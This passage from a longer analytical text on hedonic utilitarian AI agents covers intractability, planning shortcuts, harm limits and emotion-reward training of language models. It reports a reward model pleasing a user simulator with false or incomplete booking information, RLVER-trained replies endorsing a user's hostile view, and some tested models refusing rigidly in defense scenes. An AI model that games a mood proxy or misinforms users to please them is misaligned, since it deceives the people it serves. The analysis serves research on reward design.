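The sampling planner avoids it by considering fewer plans. With 20 candidates, 100 samples, six steps and three individuals, it calls the estimator 36,000 times, and doubling the number of steps only doubles the calls. If the estimator is a language model that takes a tenth of a second per answer, 36,000 calls still take an hour. The planner needs so few calls because the function that proposes the 20 candidates leaves out almost every possible plan without evaluating it.

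### The intractability objection

Philosophers raised this problem before anyone had designed a hedonic robot. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen recalls asking with Gary Varner whether a machine could compute theories such as Bentham's or Kant's. He thinks there isn't enough time to compute all the consequences of an action, so an agent also needs dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in certain ways. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser objected, in Cloos's paraphrase, that nobody can calculate every consequence of every action for everyone affected, for all time.

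Cloos replies with his distinction between the standard that makes an action right and the procedure for choosing one. He also uses it to answer the objection that utilitarianism requires omniscience because it demands the action with the best actual results. His robot would choose actions by their expected utility, given its beliefs at the time, and improve its predictions as it gathered observations.

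The distinction is a good defence of the theory. An action can be the best even if nobody has identified it, just as one route around fifty towns is the shortest whether or not anybody has found it. The distinction is less help to an engineer, because maximising expected utility also requires comparing all the plans. Cloos notes that the number of possible emergencies and injuries is exponential, so he restricts the first robot to one user, a few tasks and a controlled environment. Those restrictions do more than the distinction to make the calculation feasible.

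Stenseke's doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots* (2025) examines how the difficulty grows in different versions of the problem. The easiest version gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the value of any plan in one step. Choosing one action out of ten then takes ten questions. However, actions interact. Mopping the floor and walking the dog are both worth doing, but if the agent mops first, the dog comes back with muddy paws and dirties the clean floor. An agent that can do any selection of ten chores has 1,023 combinations to ask about, or 9,864,100 if the order matters.

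Without an oracle, the agent must also predict, and Stenseke brings together several results about how hard that is:

- Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network, the kind of model Utilibot uses, is NP-hard in general. That means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as they grow. Approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too.
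- If the agent can't observe everything that matters, such as whether Ana is asleep, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case over an unlimited future. Over a limited future an algorithm exists, but the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder than the NP problems.
- Some problems of dividing attention resist even approximation. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where a child whom nobody is watching may get up to mischief. A robot looking after several people in different rooms has a similar problem.

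Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and suggests that theories like utilitarianism may work better as ideals than as ways of deciding. The results support the first conclusion well, but they aren't enough to establish the second, because they describe the worst case over every possible network or environment, and a particular home may be much easier. Stenseke acknowledges that small problems remain manageable and that some restricted networks, such as those where each event depends only on the one before, allow fast calculation. An agent that follows moral rules instead of adding up pleasure faces similar problems if it has to work out how others will respond.

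One of the exceptions is a fast approximation method for Bayesian networks, which comes with a guarantee if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. A designer could meet that condition by deleting very unlikely events, but these include the rare accidents that a hedonic agent most needs to consider.

Given Allen's objection, an agent can't calculate everything. It can approximate, as Cloos replies, but Stenseke's results mean that no approximation is guaranteed in general to be close to the best. A designer therefore has to test the approximation in the particular case. One way is to shrink the problem until the exact calculation finishes, as it does for three steps in the table, and measure how many point-hours the approximation loses. A small loss is encouraging, though it may grow when the robot plans further ahead.

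### Shortcuts and their biases

The most obvious shortcut is to stop predicting after a few steps. Yale Scientific, a student magazine, points out that a utilitarian machine has to stop somewhere when counting the results of its action. A short horizon favours actions whose benefits come before their harms. If Ben stays up for a film, his happiness might be 2 points higher for two hours, then 1 point lower for ten hours the next day because he is tired. A robot that looks three hours ahead counts the 4 point-hours of pleasure and none of the 10 point-hours of tiredness.

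It also rejects actions whose harms come before their benefits. Suppose the dog's welfare weight is 0.6 and Ana is awake and doesn't mind the noise. Vacuuming now takes 1.5 weighted point-hours from the dog and gives Ben 3, so it is worth doing. With a horizon of one hour, the robot counts only the first of Ben's three hours, gets a total of −0.5 and doesn't vacuum. An hour later it makes the same comparison, so it would never vacuum if the dog never left the house.

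A learned value function can account for utility beyond the horizon. It is a model trained on past experience to estimate the total hedonic utility still to come from a given situation. Here it should add 2 point-hours for Ben's remaining relief, which restores the correct total of 1.5. Any estimate above 0.5 would lead to the right choice, so it doesn't have to be very accurate. But the estimates depend on the future resembling the training data. If Ana has just switched from night shifts to day shifts, they will still include utility from quiet mornings that no longer benefit anyone. They are also least reliable in unusual situations, such as a fire or a fall, because the training data contains so few of them.

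In tree search, the planner tries each branch a few times, then spends more of its time exploring further along those that have scored well so far. This helped computers to beat the best human Go players, but in a household it neglects plans that start badly. For example, waking Ana to tell her that her flight now leaves earlier begins with half an hour at −4, and the benefit comes only several steps later, when she catches the plane. Most versions return to neglected branches eventually, but a robot with two seconds to decide may run out of time first.

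The remaining two shortcuts are to accept any option that is good enough and to store rules for routine cases. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, compares both with exhaustive search in a small simulation of ten situations. Each possible action had a fixed value between −40 and +40, which a program could learn only by trying the action. Each program made 300 decisions.

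| Program | How it chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Tried every action, then compared all their values at each decision | Reached the best values, slowly |
| Good enough | Repeated any action it had found to have a positive value | Much faster, but settled for satisfactory values |
| Stored rules | Tried every action, then saved the best one as a rule for that situation | Reached the best values at a twentieth of the cost of exhaustive search |

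The rules did clearly best in a simulation that suited them. Each action always had the same value, so a rule could never go out of date. Exploration also did no real harm, whereas a household robot that tried every action once would wake Ana to see how she reacted. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploring every action only where none of them leads to disaster.

With a good-enough threshold, the robot's choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. If vacuuming now is worth 0.5, sweeping with a broom is worth 2 and the threshold is zero, the robot will vacuum whenever it considers vacuuming first. Since a planner tends to generate familiar actions first, the threshold makes it slow to discover better ones. Stored rules also favor familiar actions. For example, "Wait whenever the bedroom door is closed" is a sensible rule until Ana starts closing the door to keep the dog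 out. HedonMed used rules when its calculation failed, but this robot derives its rules from the calculation. It can therefore check them by running the full calculation on a random sample of routine cases and whenever the household changes.

### Discounting later feelings

Planning software often applies a discount factor to future steps, partly because a total over an endless future can be infinite without one. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, an hour of pain a week from now counts 18% as much as the same pain today, and an hour of pain a month from now counts less than 0.1% as much. An agent that copied this setting from a standard program would almost ignore suffering a month away, even though the hedonic formula gives no weight to nearness in time.

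The chance that a later effect won't happen is a legitimate reason to count it for less. Suppose the robot can fit a quieter door that will spare Ana 1 point-hour a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that she moves out. The benefit on day 100 should then count for about 37% of its full value, since that is the probability that she will still live there. This is mathematically the same as a discount factor of 0.99 per day, but the probability belongs in the world model, as part of P(o | a), where it can differ between effects. If Ana will have a painful operation on day 100 wherever she lives, the chance that she moves out is no reason to count that pain for less.

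Uncertainty about how large an effect will be doesn't justify shrinking it. If a future pain is equally likely to be −2 or −10, the agent should count it as −6, its expected value. To check whether an agent discounts later pains only because they might not happen, a designer can test how it treats a later pain that is certain to occur. If the agent still gives that pain less weight than the same pain today, it is discounting the pain because it comes later.

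### The value of finding out

A robot that is unsure can often check before it acts. Before mopping, Cloos's robot would ask whether anyone needed the kitchen. The hedonic calculation can determine when such a question is worth asking.

Return to the dog with a weight of 0.6, and let p be the probability that Ana is asleep. If she is awake, vacuuming now is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 point-hours more than waiting. If she is asleep, it also costs her 2. Its expected value is therefore

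V(now) = 1.5 − 2p

and waiting is worth 0. At p = 0.5, the robot should vacuum, for an expected 0.5. If it could find out first, it would vacuum when she was awake and wait when she was asleep, for an expected 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75. Knowing is worth the difference, 0.25 point-hours, so a check is worth making only if it costs less than that.

| Chance that Ana is asleep | Best value without checking | Value if the robot knows | Worth of knowing |
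|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 (vacuum) | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 (vacuum) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0 (either) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0 (wait) | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Knowing the answer is worth most at 75%, where the two actions have equal expected utility. When one action already has a clearly higher expected utility, the answer will seldom change the robot's choice.

Asking Ben where Ana is might annoy him mildly (−1) for two minutes, a loss of about 0.03 point-hours, which is well worth it at p = 0.5. Knocking on Ana's door is not worth it, because if the knock would disturb her sleep as much as the vacuum would, the expected loss is 1 point-hour. A hidden camera in her bedroom would reduce total utility very little as long as she never noticed it, so a designer who objects to the camera has to add a separate rule against it.

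An unreliable check can be worthless even if it takes no time. Suppose the robot listens at the door, and the room is silent 90% of the time when Ana is asleep and 40% of the time when she is awake. Silence raises the chance that she is asleep from 50% to 69%. That is still below the 75% needed to justify waiting, so the robot will vacuum whether or not it hears anything. If the room were silent only 20% of the time when Ana is awake, silence would raise the chance to 82% and the robot would wait. Listening would then be worth 0.075 point-hours.

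It may be more useful to find out how Ana feels about the noise. Suppose she is certainly asleep, and she would lose either 0.5 or 3.5 point-hours if woken, with equal probability. The average loss is still 2, so the robot waits. If it knew which loss to expect, it would vacuum in the first case, for a net gain of 1 point-hour, and wait in the second. The first case has a probability of one half, so knowing is worth 0.5 point-hours on average. The robot would have to ask her before she went to bed.

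Her answer would also be useful on later days, which a calculation for a single decision leaves out. If learning Ana's shift pattern is worth 0.25 point-hours on each of 50 mornings, it is worth 12.5 in total and justifies a much longer interruption. To account for this fully, the planner would have to treat questions as actions and plan for everything it might learn from them. No general algorithm exists for this kind of planning with hidden information over an unlimited future. In practice, the robot can instead multiply the answer's value for one decision by a rough guess at how many times it will matter.

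### Limits on harm to one person

A planner that finds the highest total may find it at one person's expense. Designers can discourage this with a penalty or prevent it with a limit. A penalty changes what the agent maximises:

maximise V(π) − λ × Σᵢ Hᵢ(π)

where π is a plan or policy, Hᵢ(π) is the harm it is expected to do to individual i, and λ is the price the agent pays for each point-hour of harm, on top of the harm already counted in V. A constrained decision problem leaves the total alone and restricts the choice, as a floor does:

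maximise V(π), subject to Hᵢ(π) ≤ d for every i

where d is the most harm that any one individual may suffer.

Suppose Ben is having a party while Ana tries to sleep. Loud music adds 1.5 point-hours for each guest and subtracts 6 for Ana, while quiet music adds 1 for each guest and subtracts 2 for her. The penalty has λ = 1, and the limit is 3.

| | Total | Total after penalty | Within the limit? |
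|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, 10 guests | 9 | 3 | No |
| Quiet, 10 guests | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Loud, 20 guests | 24 | 18 | No |
| Quiet, 20 guests | 18 | 16 | Yes |

With ten guests, the penalty and the limit both lead the agent to choose quiet music. With twenty, the penalised total favours loud music, because the extra guests' pleasure outweighs the penalty for disturbing Ana. The penalty would protect her only if λ exceeded 1.5 for twenty guests and 4 for forty. The limit protects her at any size of party, but it would also rule out a plan that reduced her total by 3.1 point-hours even if the plan saved somebody's life, unless the designer made an exception.

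*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes a constrained agent of this kind for behavioural health. It would choose supportive messages or exercises for people with conditions such as depression or addiction. The agent's information about the user consists of their engagement history, an estimate of their emotional state from text, voice or self-reports, and fairly stable facts such as diagnosis. Its reward is an engagement score plus an emotional alignment score, minus a penalty for safety violations. A separate function scores emotional or ethical harm, and the expected total of those scores must not exceed a limit, d.

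The training algorithm enforces the limit by adjusting a price. After each round it changes λ according to

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current policy and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the cost is over the limit, the price of harm rises until the policy changes. The designer therefore chooses how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm works out the price. As printed, though, the rule also lets λ fall below zero when the cost stays under the limit, and a negative price would reward the agent for causing distress. An implementation should stop λ at zero.

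The limit is also weaker than the one that protected Ana, because it applies to an average. If d is 1, a policy that causes a harm of 90 to one user in 100 and none to the others has an average harm of 0.9 and passes. The formula also discounts later harm, so with a factor of 0.9 per step, distress after 20 steps counts 12% as much as distress at the start.

To protect each person, a designer could set a hard limit on each individual's probability of harm, similar to the limit on the probability of excruciating pain. The sampling planner can check this limit by recording each individual's harm in every sampled future, but it needs many more samples. To be 95% confident that a harm has a probability below one in a thousand, the planner needs about 3,000 sampled futures in which that harm never occurs. That confidence applies only to the world model's predictions.

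The proposal also does not maximise hedonic utility, which is a different goal from engagement. Its measure of emotional alignment is the share of steps at which the agent's action has the same sign, positive or negative, as the user's emotional state. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by matching the mood of a user who stayed miserable.

Keerthana and Gupta refer in their conclusion to "our experiments", but they report no results. They describe a proposed simulation with invented users and several simpler agents for comparison: one that follows fixed rules, one that maximises engagement alone, and one that has an emotional penalty but no enforced limit. The comparison with the third would be the most informative, since it would show how much the limit adds to a penalty. The simulated users' mood tends to rise when the agent engages sensitively and fall when it ignores them, so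 a good result would mostly confirm that the algorithm can learn a rule its designers had written into the simulation. Keerthana and Gupta leave the choice of the limit, d, to whoever applies the method, and they leave to future work a proof that the trained policy will stay within it with high probability.

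## Training an agent with feelings as the reward

When the hedonic calculation supplies the reward in training, the finished policy no longer has to add anything up before it acts.

Suppose the vacuuming robot practises in many homes where somebody like Ana works nights. At first, it vacuums half the time when the bedroom door is closed. When the door is closed, the night worker is asleep four times out of five. Vacuuming scores 1.5 point-hours less than waiting if she is asleep and 0.5 more if she is awake. If waiting counts as 0, vacuuming averages −1.1, and the average over all attempts is −0.55. The learning algorithm subtracts that average from the reward for each attempt to get what researchers call the advantage. An action becomes more likely after a positive advantage and less likely after a negative one. Most attempts at vacuuming have a negative advantage, so the robot gradually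 learns to wait.

The finished robot will wait even on days when Ana is awake and vacuuming would be better, unless its sensors pick up some other sign that she is awake, such as a radio.

For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Two common training algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with the prediction. GRPO makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Both algorithms work the same way whatever the reward measures, including feelings.

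### Reward and other people's pleasure

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning agent is already "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", one who applies utilitarianism to each act separately. She concludes that the two share the same logic. Utilitarians define the good through pleasure and pain, a signal that isn't itself moral, and reinforcement learning defines it through the reward. In both, the agent should estimate which action will lead to the most good over time and choose that action.

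A calculation is hedonistic and utilitarian when it adds up everybody's pleasure and pain. Reinforcement learning resembles this mathematically, because both calculate an action's value as an expected sum. A trading program that maximises expected profit has the same structure without being hedonistic. In Roff's example of an agent that learns chess, the reward comes from winning, and the loser's disappointment isn't counted.

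Roff accepts part of this, saying that utilitarianism isn't egoism and that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike a moral agent, has no social feelings to build on. Yet several of her illustrations describe egoists. In one, a person jumps a queue because it will bring them more pleasure, but an act utilitarian would also count the annoyance of everyone behind. Roff also says that a utility maximiser would plug itself into Nozick's experience machine, which supplies the best feelings possible, and do nothing else. However, a utilitarian who could do more good outside the machine would have to stay out of it.

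The word "act" doesn't fit a trained policy very well either. Roff describes the agent as always calculating its expected reward. Some algorithms do store a value for every action, but the robot that waits at a closed door is following something closer to a rule. Her stronger point is that whoever designs the reward chooses what counts as good. A designer who wants a hedonistic utilitarian agent has to deliberately include other people's feelings in the reward.

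Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) show in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* how much that choice matters. They trained language models on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Their utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points.

| Agent | Other player | Agent's points | Other's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
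| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In any single round, an agent rewarded with its own points gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. An agent rewarded with the sum of both players' points gains 2 by cooperating. The same learning algorithm can therefore produce a selfish agent or a utilitarian one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the algorithm is utilitarian by nature.

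The summed reward has an awkward consequence. Against a player who always defects, the agent should go on cooperating and collecting nothing, because 0 + 4 is more than 1 + 1. A utilitarian might accept this if a point gives both players equal pleasure. (Defecting could still pay if it taught the other player to cooperate later.)

Tennant and colleagues report that training with moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some strategies carried over to other games with a small table of payoffs. Their earlier paper, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards based on consequences with rewards based on norms in three such games. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a language model trained only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only if the training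 used repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot.

These results suggest that a policy can learn from explicit moral rewards and apply some of what it learned elsewhere. But the utilitarian reward aggregates points in a game rather than feelings, so it implements the aggregation rule without the hedonic estimator.

### RLVER and its simulated user

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Chinese technology company Tencent for training a language model to comfort people. The method rewards the model based on the mood of a simulated user who has a problem. It estimates that user's feelings in detail, but not anyone else's.

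One reason to use a simulator is that ordinary training on human ratings doesn't measure whether comforting replies help. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Emotion* that a model trained this way learns only which phrases annotators rate highly. They also note that social feelings lack clear measurements, and that in a long interaction it is hard to tell which action caused which feeling. A simulator produces a score after every reply, which helps with both problems if the score is accurate.

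Each simulated user has a persona, a background to the conversation, an explicit goal and a hidden intention. Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios covering eight kinds of goal, on topics such as academic stress and quarrels. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The simulator opens a conversation in character.
2. The model replies.
3. The simulator reasons about how the reply would make its character feel, writes down the character's inner thoughts and updates a mood score from 0 to 100.
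4. It writes the character's next message in line with the new mood.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the character reaches its emotional goal, its mood falls to 0 or the conversation reaches ten turns.
6. The final mood, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation, and the algorithm adjusts the model.

The "V" in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a word borrowed from training on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Here, it means that each change in the character's mood follows from reasoning that the simulator has written out. A researcher can read that reasoning but can't check it against the character's feelings, because the character isn't a real person. Wang and colleagues say that the score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. That supports using the score to measure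 empathy, but not happiness, since someone can feel thoroughly understood and still be miserable.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it with PPO and with GRPO, each with and without an instruction to write out its thinking before replying. They tested the trained models on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulator, and on general chat.

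| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Ended at 100 | Ended below 10 | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | **79.2** | 42% | 9% | **62.1** |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched a much larger model at emotional support. In general chat it was still about 21 points behind, and 30% of its conversations still ended with a mood score below 10. It kept most of its other abilities. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on a coding test.

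Training also shifted the model from offering solutions to offering sympathy and praise. Advice stayed rare, though in the best version it became more useful. Early in training, each piece of advice lowered the user's mood by about 4 points, while later advice raised it. Sympathy may suit people who want to talk, but the simulator also favors it because the simulation ends after ten turns and later effects don't count. If Ben complains that his boiler is broken, sympathy may leave him in a better mood at the end of the chat than a plumber's number would, but he will spend the night without heating.

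A mood score can reflect changes in what a person needs better than a checklist of good replies can. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that someone may want reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later, while most checklists stay fixed throughout. A simulator can react badly to advice in the second turn and well to the same advice in the eighth. Asking users which kind of support they prefer doesn't solve the problem, according to *Echo-N1* (2025), because what people say they want can differ from what they need at that moment. When the two differ, a model that follows the stated preference is rewarded for giving the wrong kind of support.

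The learned sympathy can also do harm. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user who was angry about a relationship. The untrained model repeated general relationship advice, and the user's mood score ended at 45. The RLVER model endorsed the user's hostile view, which worsened the conflict, and the score fell to 10. A newer model identified that the user wanted credit for their creative work, and the score reached 98. The example comes from researchers promoting the newer model, so it is weak evidence of how often RLVER fails this way.

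Wang and colleagues also tried training with a harsher simulator. It accepted 33% of the model's strategies, compared with 52% for the ordinary one, and revealed less about its feelings. The thinking version of the model trained this way scored only 66.4, and the version without thinking only 19.8. Both did worse than the ordinarily trained models, even when tested with the harsher simulator. A likely reason is that the algorithm learns from differences between attempts, so it has little to learn from if almost every attempt leaves the user equally unhappy.

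### The final mood and the moods before it

Because the reward is the final mood, the moods along the way don't count. Consider two conversations of three turns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Final mood | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 90 | **90** | 43 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 80 | 80 | **75** |

RLVER's reward favours A, although the person in B feels better for most of the conversation. (Wang and colleagues also mention using the current mood as a reward for each turn, but in their experiments the final mood is the reward for the entire conversation.)

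The final mood may still be a good proxy if it lasts. Suppose each turn takes two minutes. B is then ahead by 190 point-minutes (mood points multiplied by minutes) when the conversation ends, and A gains 10 for every minute that both final moods persist, so A overtakes B after 19 minutes. Talking about a bereavement can make someone feel worse for half an hour but better for a week, and a reward that counted only the average mood during the talk would train the agent to change the subject. The reward should therefore cover the moods during the conversation and an estimate of what follows, which a simulation that stops at the last message can't provide.

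Adding up the raw mood scores would bring back the problem of the missing zero. Ten turns at 40 add up to 400, while three turns at 90 add up to 270, so the agent would learn to keep a mildly unhappy person talking. If 50 is neutral, subtracting it from every score changes the totals to −100 and +120, and the shorter conversation gets the higher reward.

Rewarding the change in mood at each turn also leaves out the moods in the middle of the conversation. *MICA* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, based on how far each reply reduces the user's unmet emotional needs. It argues against rewarding the state itself because a poor reply to someone who already feels fine would get a higher reward than an excellent reply to someone in despair. That is a good reason to reward changes when the aim is to judge individual replies. But the changes add up to the difference between the last state and the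 first. If both people start at 40, the changes in A are −20, 0 and +70, a total of 50, while those in B are +30, +5 and +5, a total of 40, so A still scores higher. An agent that should care about the whole conversation needs the sum of the states as its objective, and can use the changes only to work out which reply deserves the credit.

### EIBench: anchors and credit for each turn

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is both a test and a training environment. It has 2,222 scenarios, 213 of them reserved for testing. After each of the agent's replies, Qwen3-Max, the large language model that simulates the user, updates two numbers between 0 and 100. The first, a, is the intensity of the user's negative emotion. The second, t, is the state of the relationship, meaning how far the user trusts the agent and wants to continue. The two can diverge, because a user can calm down and still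 distrust the agent.

Each scenario has three anchors on both scales: where the user starts, what a realistic success would look like and what a clear failure would look like. A score of 0 means no change from the start, +1 means reaching the success anchor and −1 means reaching the failure anchor. Between them,

f(x) = (x − start) / (success − start), if x has moved towards success

f(x) = −(x − start) / (failure − start), if x has moved towards failure

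Anything beyond an anchor counts as +1 or −1. The final score is the average of f(a) and f(t).

Suppose a customer starts with a = 75 and t = 15. The success anchors are 35 for a and 55 for t, and the failure anchors are 95 and 0. If the conversation ends at a = 55 and t = 45, the emotion score is −20 / −40 = 0.5 and the relationship score is 30 / 40 = 0.75, so the final score, which is their average, is 0.625. If it ends at a = 85 and t = 12, the scores are −0.5 and −0.2, and the final score is −0.35.

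The anchors put different scenarios on one scale of progress, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure feeling. In the example, calming the customer by 20 points raises the score by 0.5, while upsetting them by 20 lowers it by 1, because the failure anchor is closer to the starting point than the success anchor is. With a less ambitious target, the same 20 points of relief might raise the score by 1. A hedonic calculation would have to use the changes in a directly. Even then, it would miss most pleasure, since the lowest band of a covers calm, neutral and positive moods alike. Half of the score measures the relationship, which matters to a hedonic agent only through the feelings it leads to.

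The final score gives the algorithm a single number for as many as eight replies. Zhu and colleagues therefore add credit for each turn:

turn reward = ½ × (fall in a) / 100 + ½ × (rise in t) / 100

advantage of a reply = A + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

where A is the usual GRPO advantage, which compares the conversation's final score with those of other attempts at the same scenario. Suppose A is 0.4 and three replies have turn rewards of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.04. Their average is 0.02, so the advantages are 0.85, −0.35 and 0.70. The algorithm makes the second reply less likely although the conversation as a whole went well. Subtracting the average matters because the corrections then add up to zero, and the final score alone determines how good the conversation was. This also means that the method, like RLVER, optimises the end state.

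The table shows what training did to Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Scene | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A user has lost her job and hasn't told her family | −43.3 | +43.5 |
| Defense | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | −21.4 | +0.2 |
| Repair | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | −35.9 | +15.6 |
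| Charm | The model plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate | +14.6 | +37.8 |
| Average | | −22.4 | +22.4 |

Assigning credit to each turn accounted for most of the improvement. The average reached only −4.9 when this step was left out, and +10.0 when the average turn reward was not subtracted. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from +3.4 to +28.7, above every commercial model in the comparison. Both model sizes lost two to four points on a difficult mathematics test and otherwise changed little.

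### Refusals and absent third parties

All fifteen models that Zhu and colleagues compared scored below zero on the defense scenes, where the model has to resist pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall average, +23.0, but scored −14.6 on these scenes. Some models refused rigidly, while others gave long, polite replies that missed the user's concern.

In one case, a customer asked for a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit was 14 days. The untrained Qwen3-8B repeated the policy at every turn, and the customer ended with a = 91 and t = 8, a score of −0.81. The trained version asked what had gone wrong and learned that the product lacked a feature. It offered to report the fault and give a credit for the wasted time. The customer ended with a = 52 and t = 58, a score of +0.38, although the test's rubric describes someone with an emotion score of 52 as "visibly upset".

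Zhu and colleagues set the success anchor, which is a perfect score, at a realistic outcome. In a defense scene, that means a user who is less frustrated and still willing to talk, but not happy about the refusal. An average of +22.4 is less than a quarter of the way to that anchor, so most of the simulated users presumably still had plenty to be unhappy about.

A hedonic agent might have no reason to refuse the refund. Granting it would please the customer, and the scoring formula has no term for following the policy, so a model that gave in could score well unless the simulator happened to react badly. The best reason to refuse is usually the effect on someone else. In another scenario, Lin is furious with a friend, Sam, and wants Wei, played by the model, to drop Sam from a weekend trip. Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell. Dropping Sam would make Lin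 feel better tonight and Sam much worse, but only Lin has a mood score. Under the formula given at the start, the reward would be the sum of the changes in how both people feel, so the designer would need a second simulator to play Sam. RLVER and EIBench both leave out this aggregation rule. The game experiments include it but don't account for feelings.

### Emotion rewards when there is a job to do

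Sometimes the person mainly wants something done. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system called LUSTER to help people find and book things. At each turn, it generates several possible replies, and a user simulator reacts to each one with an emotion that counts as +1, 0 or −1. The reward is relative:

emotion advantage = (emotion after this reply − average over the replies) / standard deviation

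If the reactions to four replies are 0, 0, −1 and −1, the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A neutral reaction earns a positive reward because the alternatives annoyed the user. Scoring replies against each other suits a choice between actions, where only differences matter, and it avoids blaming the system for a user who arrived in a bad mood. The drawback is that it ignores how strong a feeling is. Mild irritation and fury both count as −1, so the system can't learn from the reward which one to avoid more.

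Feng and colleagues also trained the system with a separate reward for completing the task.

| Training | Task success | Average user sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion modelling or reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.327 |
| Emotion reward only | 49.0% | **0.404** |
| Task reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both rewards | **58.0%** | 0.352 |

All three trained versions had also learned to recognise the user's emotion. With the emotion reward alone, the simulated users were happiest and got the least done. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system could please the simulator with a reply that contained false or incomplete information. A real user would be upset later, on arriving at a hotel that had no booking. The result is therefore weak evidence against using feelings as the reward, though it is better evidence against counting only the feelings a user has during the conversation. Adding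 a reward for task success is a practical repair, because it stands in for the later feelings that the simulator leaves out.

The drop in task success may also depend on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker starting model, the emotion reward alone raised task success from 47.2% to 49.8%.

### From simulated moods to real people

RLVER and EIBench show that a language model can learn to improve a score that a second language model produces. Whether the first model learns to make people feel better depends on how accurately the second predicts people's feelings, and language models make systematic errors about feelings, particularly those of unhappy people.

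The trained Qwen3-8B kept most of its improvement on EIBench when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the users instead of Qwen3-Max, scoring +16.6. It gained much less on the Sentient Benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, rising from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER's model, which had trained with DeepSeek-V3, gained about 66 points on that benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two projects started from different models and used different scenarios, but it suggests that much of RLVER's gain may come from learning what one simulator responds to.

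Two simulators can also share the same mistakes, so Zhu and colleagues had 42 annotators play the user in EIBench's scenarios, talk to two anonymous models side by side and choose the one that handled the situation better. Over 4,416 comparisons, the annotators' ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Each correlation leaves out the simulator's own model, because each simulator ranked itself much higher than the other did (third rather than eleventh for Qwen3-Max, and second rather than tenth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The annotators also ranked Google's two Gemini models higher than the simulators did, apparently because Gemini used phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

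This is good evidence that the simulator can distinguish better models from worse ones. It is weaker evidence about mood, because the annotators were acting out someone else's problem and chose a winner instead of reporting how they felt. They also did not compare the models from before and after training. The simulator may be less reliable for a model trained for 250 steps to score well on it than for ordinary models.

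The most direct evidence comes from LUSTER, which Feng and colleagues tested by paying people to complete assigned tasks with it and then rate their own feelings from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for the system trained with both rewards and 4.05 for the version without emotion training, from about a hundred ratings each. The difference favours emotion training, but the researchers report statistical significance only for comparisons with an older system. The participants also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users in training, so the test conversations differed from those the system had learned from.

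## How optimisation corrupts the estimate, and how to test for it

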